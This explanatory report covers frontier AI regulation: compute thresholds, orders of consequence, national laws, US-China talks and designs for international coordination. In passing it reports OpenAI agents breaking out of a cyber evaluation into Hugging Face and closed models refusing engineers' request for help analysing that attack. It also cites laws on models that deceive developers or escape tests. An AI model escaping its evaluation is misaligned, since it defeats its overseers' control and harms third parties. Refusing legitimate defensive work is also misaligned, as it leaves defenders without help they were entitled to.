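# Regulating frontier AI across countries, and the developers who ignore the wider consequences

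## What is frontier AI regulation, and what are second- and third-order consequences?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules that governments apply to the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The rules cover developers, meaning the companies, laboratories and state bodies that train these systems, not the far larger number of people and firms that only use or sell them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable systems at a given time, usually those built with the most computation, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next.

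Definitions of frontier AI differ. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for highly capable models that might have skills dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, but concedes that a binding law would need a much more precise definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), with contributors from Tencent, Huawei and several Western universities, also defines frontier AI by capability, without a numerical threshold. It includes robots and agents built on frontier models (agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses size instead, covering the largest models yet, where they may also threaten national security. Size is practical for legislators because a developer knows before training how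 much computation it will use, but not what the finished model will be able to do.

### Rules on development and rules on use

A developer takes a model through roughly four stages. The first is training, which takes months, when software adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In testing, staff and sometimes outsiders probe the model for dangerous skills and weak safeguards. Internal use often follows, when the company's own engineers use the model for code and experiments before any customer sees it. The last stage is release. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it refuse requests, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can run or change the resulting open-weight model, and nobody can recall it.

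A rule on use applies at the end of this process, to the bank that scores loan applicants with a model or the clinic that summarises patient notes with one. The regulator can wait for a complaint, and the person responsible is usually close to the harm. Waiting works less well for frontier models because, as Belfield observes, people often learn what a system can do only after training or even deploying it, and by then someone may have stolen the weights. Harm can also occur before release, and a law confined to released products would not cover it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests frontier systems, reported in August that the agents were undergoing a cyber evaluation at the time.

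Rules on development therefore start earlier. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists risk assessments and safety and security measures among the things a government could require. Belfield sets out duties for each stage. Before training, the developer would notify the government and submit a risk assessment, which might one day become a request for permission like those required for rocket launches. During training, it would protect the weights against theft, while large data centres would report how customers use their chips. At release, it would hand over its test results, and a regulator might eventually decide whether the model can be released. Belfield thinks such a regime could focus on five to ten very large companies.

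A rule on development affects every later use of the model, including harmless ones, before anyone has shown harm. This is a serious reason to prefer rules on use. Supporters of development rules mostly respond by trying to cover very few models, which requires a way to identify them.

### Training compute as a dividing line

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

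6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Belfield described in 2024 as an emerging standard (actual laws differ on the number), the model described above would be exempt. Doubling its training data would raise its compute to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the duties would apply. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, which is ten thousand times as much but still only a fifth of the threshold.

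Compute is a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. Anderljung and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given dangerous skill, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it keeps covering only a handful of systems. A single threshold cannot keep catching dangerous systems and stay limited to a handful for long. The World Internet Conference adds that specialised skills and access to tools also affect how risky a system is, whatever its size. A compute threshold is probably best understood as an easy first filter that helps regulators decide where to look before there is anything to test.

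### Counting the orders of consequence

Many of the harms that worry regulators follow only indirectly from what the developer does. Writers on technology have had terms for such effects since at least the 1960s, and Bauer, Rosenbloom and Sharp (1969) used one as the title of a book, *Second-order consequences*. In 1976 Joe Coates, who led a programme on technology assessment at the US National Science Foundation, defined it as the study of a technology's effects on society, with the emphasis on those that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". IAIA, the professional association for impact assessment, still gives his definition on its *Technology Assessment* page.

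Coates also worked out a chain of consequences for television, which Porter adapted in *Technology Assessment* (1995). First, people have a new source of entertainment at home. Second, they stay in instead of going to clubs and bars. Third, neighbours meet less and know each other less well. By the sixth step, couples rely on each other for nearly everything, and some divorce. The chains for the car and the refrigerator also end in divorce. Porter calls these analyses "semi-serious", and they illustrate why long chains are unreliable. If each of the five steps after the first had a 70% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), the sixth would follow about 17% of the time. Nobody can reasonably blame a manufacturer for failing to foresee the sixth step, though they might for the second or third.

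For frontier AI, it is useful to classify consequences by how many rounds of other people's reactions lead to them. A first-order consequence is the direct result of an action. A second-order consequence comes from how others respond to that result, and a third-order consequence comes from the responses to those responses.

People also use these terms more loosely. An undated personal note, *second order consequences*, collects several conflicting definitions and settles on counting how many times someone makes a decision in a chain of events. By that count, every fall in a row of dominoes is a first-order effect, because no one makes a decision along the way. The note also quotes a 2014 study of the environmental effects of information technology, in which Börjesson Rivera and colleagues declined to separate second-order from third-order effects because they thought the line often depended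 on the researcher's discipline. They did count an effect as first-order when it is part of a product's purpose, which is a useful convention for software releases.

### One release, followed through

If a developer publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking skills, the direct result is that people download and use it, which is the purpose of a release. Some of them use it to defend networks and others to attack them.

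In August 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the strongest open-weight model yet on offensive hacking tasks, though well behind the leading American systems, and that its safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or carrying out offensive operations. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model, so better ones might not have helped much. Open-weight models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's engineers asked leading closed models to help them understand the attack, and the models refused on security grounds. An engineer there told Swissinfo, for *Switzerland’s open AI model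 could help guard the web*, that they had to use open models instead.

Most of these gains and losses are externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker. The developer does not pay for a hospital's week offline or collect anything from a firm that found a vulnerability in its own software in time.

The second-order consequences begin with rivals, who have a reason to release their own models sooner and shorten testing when they see customers drift to a free one. Some evidence fits this. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute warns that defenders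 therefore have less time to prepare, as The Decoder reports in *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But these results measure only the models' skill, not their developers' motives, and cheaper training methods would narrow the gap just as well as a race would.

Rivals can also respond with caution. In October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data before publishing the weights. On the company's own test, which nobody has independently verified, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts, The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still beat its predecessor. On 4 November Tencent followed with Hy4, an open model that it said was trained without data on exploit development or penetration testing, according to The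 Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. So the release alone doesn't show whether a second-order effect will be good or bad.

Third-order consequences include how governments respond. A state may loosen its rules to help its own developers catch up with faster rivals, or tighten them if faster releases lead to a run of break-ins. China proposed tighter rules in October 2026, with draft export controls that would, according to The Indian Express, ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. Whether this counts as a third-order consequence depends on whether the drafters were responding to rival releases or to the attacks themselves, and the public reasons (threats to infrastructure, defence industry and government systems) do not make that clear. Real chains of consequences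 branch and skip steps, and they also loop, since looser rules make the next release easier.

### Why people miss consequences, and when they have not missed them

Explanations of such oversights usually start with a 1936 article by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in which he gave five sources of the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. Later sociologists have adjusted the list. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015), for example, also includes complexity.

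The first reason people fail to foresee consequences is ignorance. Sometimes the knowledge does not exist, and sometimes getting it would take longer than the decision allows. A developer cannot test a model for a skill that nobody has thought of. The second reason is error, where people have information but reason badly from it, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. For example, a developer might assume that a fourth release is safe because the first three were uneventful.

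Merton called his third source the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the intended result so much that they never consider further effects. A whole company can do this when it is focused on a launch date, and the behaviour may serve its immediate goal perfectly well. Values can have the same effect when people feel bound to act in a certain way and think weighing the results is irrelevant. Merton's example, taken from Max Weber, was the Protestant ethic, whose discipline and thrift produced wealth that then eroded the discipline. A modern example would be a developer that publishes model weights because it believes openness is right in itself.

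The fifth source is prediction. People respond to a public forecast, and their response can make it false. Merton thought that Marx's forecast of growing misery had helped to spur the labour organising that made it less true. The fears about AI-assisted hacking in 2026 may likewise look overdone in hindsight if the filtering at Moonshot and Tencent works. A forecast can also help make itself true, since developers who expect a race have a reason to speed up their own work.

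All five sources explain consequences that the actor did not anticipate. Merton's word was "unanticipated", which differs from "unintended". A developer may fully expect criminals to use its model, wish that they wouldn't, and publish anyway. The harm is then unintended but anticipated, so none of the five sources accounts for it. Immediate interest is a borderline case, because a developer may be unaware of a harm only because it preferred not to look when it easily could have.

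Other developers have considered the risk and sincerely judge it small. They can point out that closed models had the same skills months earlier, or argue, as Moonshot does, that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software. They may be right. Outsiders also disagree, and some change their minds. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that people had begun to call "Black October". He described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise, but he also read the strain on incident-response staff as a sign that the system was working. A disclosed vulnerability has not necessarily been exploited, and the wave alone does not show whether open or closed models found the flaws.

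Developers who are ignorant of the wider consequences, indifferent to them or sincerely optimistic about them look much the same from outside, because all three release the model. Telling them apart mostly requires records of which tests the developer ran, what its staff warned about, and how it responded to bad results. Moonshot's October release doesn't fit ignorance or indifference very well. The company saw a danger, gave up some performance to reduce it, and announced a model that was, by its own account, better at hacking than the last one.

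A rule on frontier development can fail in three ways, which need very different remedies. First, the danger may have been unforeseen or sincerely misjudged as small, in which case more testing and shared evidence might have helped. Second, the developer may not have cared about the danger. More evidence is then useless unless it comes with a penalty or a licence that the developer stands to lose. Third, the developer may have been out of reach, either in a state that never joined the agreement (a holdout) or beyond the practical power of the states that did. A fine that would deter any company at home does not deter a developer that has no assets, staff or customers where the fine applies.

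## What do national laws require, and what have governments agreed between them?

No treaty limits the training of frontier models, so a developer's duties depend on national and state law. As of December 2026, the European Union, China and South Korea have binding rules in force. The United States has no federal statute on frontier development, but California has binding rules in force and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

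| Law | Trigger | Stages covered | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Mainly release and afterwards; the duty to notify can arise during training | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if they place the model on the EU market |
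| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million | Release, plus reports on the risks of internal use | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No explicit rule; depends on ties to California |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Similar to California | State Attorney General, alongside a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
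| China's Interim Measures for generative AI | A generative AI service for the public in mainland China | Training data and algorithms behind the service, checks before launch, and use | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | No single maximum; other laws set the fines, and regulators can suspend a service | Yes, if they serve the mainland public |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (safety duties) | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus further criteria | Risk management over the model's life, for developers that also provide AI to others | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Yes, if they affect the Korean market or Korean users |

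The compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the worked example above, exceeds the European threshold but not the American or Korean ones. China's rules have no compute threshold. They cover even a small model if it runs a public chatbot, but may not cover a huge model that nobody outside the company can use.

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Unless the developer successfully contests this, it must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have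 until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the 3% cap on fines is €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, though a recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

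The practical detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model before release, and have as little as two days to report the worst incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

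OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still binds everyone who places such a model on the European market, so a developer that refuses to sign has to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is largely a disclosure law. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing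 or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The company, not the state, sets the level of safety in that framework, and California can fine the company for violating it. This makes public promises enforceable without legislators having to set technical standards that would soon be out of date, but it also gives companies an incentive to promise less.

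Because of its revenue test, California does not require a framework from a well-funded laboratory that has no product and therefore no sales, even if it trains a model far above 10^26 FLOP. Legislators wanted to spare small companies, which is reasonable enough in most industries, but a frontier AI company can spend billions before it earns anything.

New York legislators amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The act has a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

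### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that such a company may have to complete security assessments and filings before launch. After launch, it must control content, protect users and label what the AI generates. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms behind a service. But the rules don't cover a company that only develops models without offering them to the public.

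TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, that covers much more of frontier development. It lists risks such as models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and breaking out of test environments, and recommends that developers validate safety during training. But the framework is guidance, and Zhao notes that it gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to keep monitoring a training run. The committee's guides on AI agents, including one opened for consultation on 18 September, are not mandatory standards either.

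Rules of this kind are hard to apply to open-weight models. Zhao thinks publishing weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, also runs a public chatbot, so regulators can hold it responsible for that service. They have much less control over copies of the model's weights that other people run.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers above the threshold must identify and reduce risks over a model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can fine a developer for poor risk management only if the developer disobeys an order to correct the problem. It also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

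The United Kingdom, which hosted the first international AI safety summit, still has no frontier AI law. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill to introduce them. The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily.

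### The months before release

Suppose a company trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, has no plans to release it, and spends nine months using it only internally to speed up its own AI research. During that time, the model could help build its successor or escape from a test environment, but the laws above regulate such internal use only lightly.

In the EU, the company would probably have to notify the Commission during training, because it must do so within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. Its duties after that are less certain. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But according to the Act's preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so it is open to dispute whether the exemption covers a powerful model that stays in-house. Signatories of the code have promised to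 assess risk throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at chosen points in development, so the code may require more of them before release than the Act does.

California's SB 53 comes closest to regulating internal use directly. A large developer must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it arranges another schedule. Its published framework must also cover the possibility that a model gets around the company's own oversight. But SB 53 gives no official the power to stop internal use. A company that only uses its model internally would fall outside China's Interim Measures, which cover services offered to the public. It would probably also fall outside South Korea's safety duties, which apply to businesses that provide AI to others.

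The definition of an incident also matters. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape like the one that ended at Hugging Face in July, if it physically hurt nobody, would have to qualify another way, most likely under a clause on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. That clause requires a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk and excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, so lawyers could argue at length over whether it covers such an escape.

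Governments have reasons for not regulating this stage. Most experiments never become products, and a duty to report each of them would overwhelm regulators with paperwork. Giving outsiders access to unreleased models also creates another way for someone to steal them. Legislators wrote the European exemption partly to protect freedom of research. These are good arguments for exempting small experiments, but weaker ones for exempting the few largest training runs, which regulators could identify by how much compute they use.

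Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, has proposed going further than any of these laws. As Zhao describes it, an independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory during training with the same access as an employee, and extra checks would begin once a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. Chinese regulators can already inspect data and algorithms, but neither China nor the United States requires developers to have an outside evaluator continuously present.

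### The American federal position

The main US federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not only systems more capable than humans. The companies promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

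The administration has meanwhile tried to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the chronology. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told a Justice Department task force to contest such laws and made states with "onerous" AI rules ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one takes Congress or the courts. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

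Technology companies support a single standard because they would otherwise have to follow many different ones. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly because businesses would adopt AI faster and generate more tax revenue. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The objection to differing state laws is also stronger for AI in general than for frontier development, where New York has deliberately brought its rules closer to California's.

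The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in the summer of 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Unlike the state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This power could therefore apply to the nine months of internal use in the example above, but only in an emergency and only if the Secretary knew about the danger in time.

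As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The full text had not come out by the end of the month. The bill may no longer be bipartisan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

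The midterm elections in November improved the prospects for stricter rules. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join if the Democratic count stayed where it was. H.R. 9925 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

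Several rival bills are more drastic. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as accelerating AI research or continuing to run when someone tries to shut it down, rather than by compute. Ted Lieu plans to push an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

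### Declarations and a convention

Governments have agreed on much less together than some of them require at home. In November 2023, at the first in a series of AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration committed them to cooperate on understanding the risks but imposed no duty on any developer.

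At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Unlike most of the laws in the table, this promise covers development as well as release, but it is voluntary and each company chooses its own thresholds.

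The later summits focused more on access to AI and its economic benefits. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that again created no binding duties.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only treaty in this group. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed it under President Biden. A state that signs must also ratify the convention before it is bound to carry it out. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

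It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies and companies use AI. States do not have to apply it to national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with those rights. It therefore has the same gap before release as the national laws.

In September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 endorsers, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. The endorsers want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore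 a new institution. The call is not binding, and neither the United Kingdom nor the two states with the strongest developers, the United States and China, signed it.

### What Washington and Beijing object to

Trump gave his reasons at the UN General Assembly the day after the call. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that he said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and compared warnings about AI to predictions about global warming that he considers false. In November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. He also called AI "almost completely good", but said it has some bad elements that need watching.

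Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes Trump as saying that whoever wins the AI race wins outright. On that view, an international body that slowed American developers could give the lead to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent adds that a lead for American laboratories is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This strategic argument is a serious reason to reject a shared rule if China would ignore it. It is a less convincing reason to reject domestic safety rules, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company.

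China's government presents itself as the side that wants cooperation. In July, Xi Jinping said that no single country should dominate AI and called for international cooperation on developing it. In September, when Reuters asked about American calls to slow frontier development, a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that threat narratives, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Zhao thinks the spokesman was responding to how the calls were framed and was not taking a position on any particular way of slowing down. Beijing has reason to be suspicious, because Amodei's essay proposed both pacing development and preserving the American lead, for example by blocking chip sales to China. But China did not sign the September call either, and its own rules on the most severe frontier risks are still only guidance.

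A bilateral channel suits both positions better than a global regulator would, because it requires no outside inspector and lets each government decide what its developers may do.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not include chip export controls. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and both governments published written accounts.

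In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the substance, so the existence of the agreement is well established, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the ministry's one-page statement as light on detail.

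Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the U.S.-China channel or what a notification would contain. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

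These details would decide whether the channel helps. If an American developer lost control of agents that then attacked a Chinese company, a quick warning might keep Beijing from treating the attack as a deliberate act by Washington. For that to work, the developer would have to notice the escape and tell its government, and officials would have to pass the warning on despite the embarrassment. Neither published account describes a requirement to do so.

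Bessent has described a wider agenda in speeches. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight. That agenda would bring the talks much closer to frontier development, but so far it is one official's account. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News group, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Neither government appears to have published an outcome.

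### The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The written record of this meeting is mostly Chinese. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not present this as a joint commitment. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan, but it concerns their relationship as a whole.

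The Chinese accounts do not fully match either. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* describes a readout in which Trump welcomed cooperation on "super intelligence", but Xinhua's English text does not include that remark. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

The best-known result of the meeting comes from a television interview on 20 November, in which Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks.

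Bessent's two formulations differ. The first requires a human in every military decision that involves AI, while the second would permit autonomous action that was not "major". A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle might break the first rule but comply with the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would still have to define a major action and decide how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

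Two years earlier, in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding would cover far more military activity, but less of it is in writing. Both concern how armed forces use AI, and neither would affect how companies train models.

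Trump also said that he had discussed AI with Xi and that both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Together with his speech in the same city against "globalist regulation", this suggests that he objects more to outside control than to rules in general. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

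## How would national rules work together if states agreed?

Researchers have proposed several ways to join national rules on frontier AI into one system, differing mainly in how much each state would have to trust the others. Under the loosest proposal, a state accepts another country's safety tests. Under the strictest, American and Chinese inspectors work inside data centres in both countries, and nobody may train a new model on the scale of the current best ones.

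To compare the designs, suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times California's threshold and fifty times the European one. Training would take about four months on 100,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed.

### Mutual recognition of safety tests

Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own law and regulator but agrees to accept safety tests from the other states. Trade negotiators already use this approach for products such as telecoms equipment. In a narrow version, a British laboratory tests a model against European standards and the EU accepts the report, so the EU only has to trust the laboratory's competence. In a broader version, the EU accepts a test against British standards as equivalent to its own, so it also has to trust Britain's judgement about which risks matter.

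Developers in member states save money because they test a model once instead of once per market. Small states also get results from tests they could not afford to run. The penalty for cheating is mild. If a government institute passes models it has barely examined, the other members stop accepting its reports, and developers in its country go back to testing in each market.

The network of government AI safety institutes that Belfield described in 2024 provides some groundwork. It included the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, along with the EU's AI Office. But mutual recognition works best where countries already require similar tests, and these countries don't. California lets each developer choose its own methods, so a European official who wanted to accept Californian tests would first have to find out which methods each developer had used.

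In a member state, the developer in the example could start its training run without approval, unless national law required it. The home institute would test the finished model, and the developer would use the report in every member's market. A developer outside the arrangement could do the same training and would have to pay for separate tests only when it wanted to sell abroad. If it kept the model in-house, it would need no test. Members' developers could also engage in regulatory arbitrage by moving to whichever member had the easiest test.

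### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger arrangement called jurisdictional certification. An international body would set minimum standards and certify the states whose laws and regulators met them, rather than certifying companies or models. Each state would still license and inspect its own developers, much as states oversee their own airlines while an international organisation audits that oversight.

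Trade restrictions would give states a reason to seek the certificate. Certified states would ban imports of AI-reliant products from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. A state might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate, which would discourage certified states from quietly trading with uncertified ones.

In aviation, auditing states saves an international body from auditing every airline. Frontier AI has fewer serious developers than there are states, so that advantage is smaller. The stronger argument for auditing states is political, since governments that would never let a foreign inspector into their leading AI company might let one examine their regulator. An auditor can read the law, count the regulator's technical staff and ask how often it has refused a licence. It would have much more trouble noticing that a competent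 regulator had licensed a favoured company it should have refused.

The penalty also falls on a whole economy, so members may hesitate to use it. Withdrawing a large exporter's certificate would hurt everyone who buys from it. If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban much of the software their own companies rely on. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a training run by an army.

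For the example run, a developer in a certified state would apply to its national regulator, and the international body would see the file only if it came up in an audit. In an uncertified state, the developer could still train on chips it already had, but it would lose customers in certified states and probably its supply of new chips. Those losses would matter a lot to a company that depends on exports and less to one with a large home market.

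### Licences, an agency and a chip agreement

Belfield also proposes certifying national regimes, but adds inspections and a more specific penalty. National regulators would license developers, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise national rules and monitor compliance. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which gives states without a frontier developer a reason to join.

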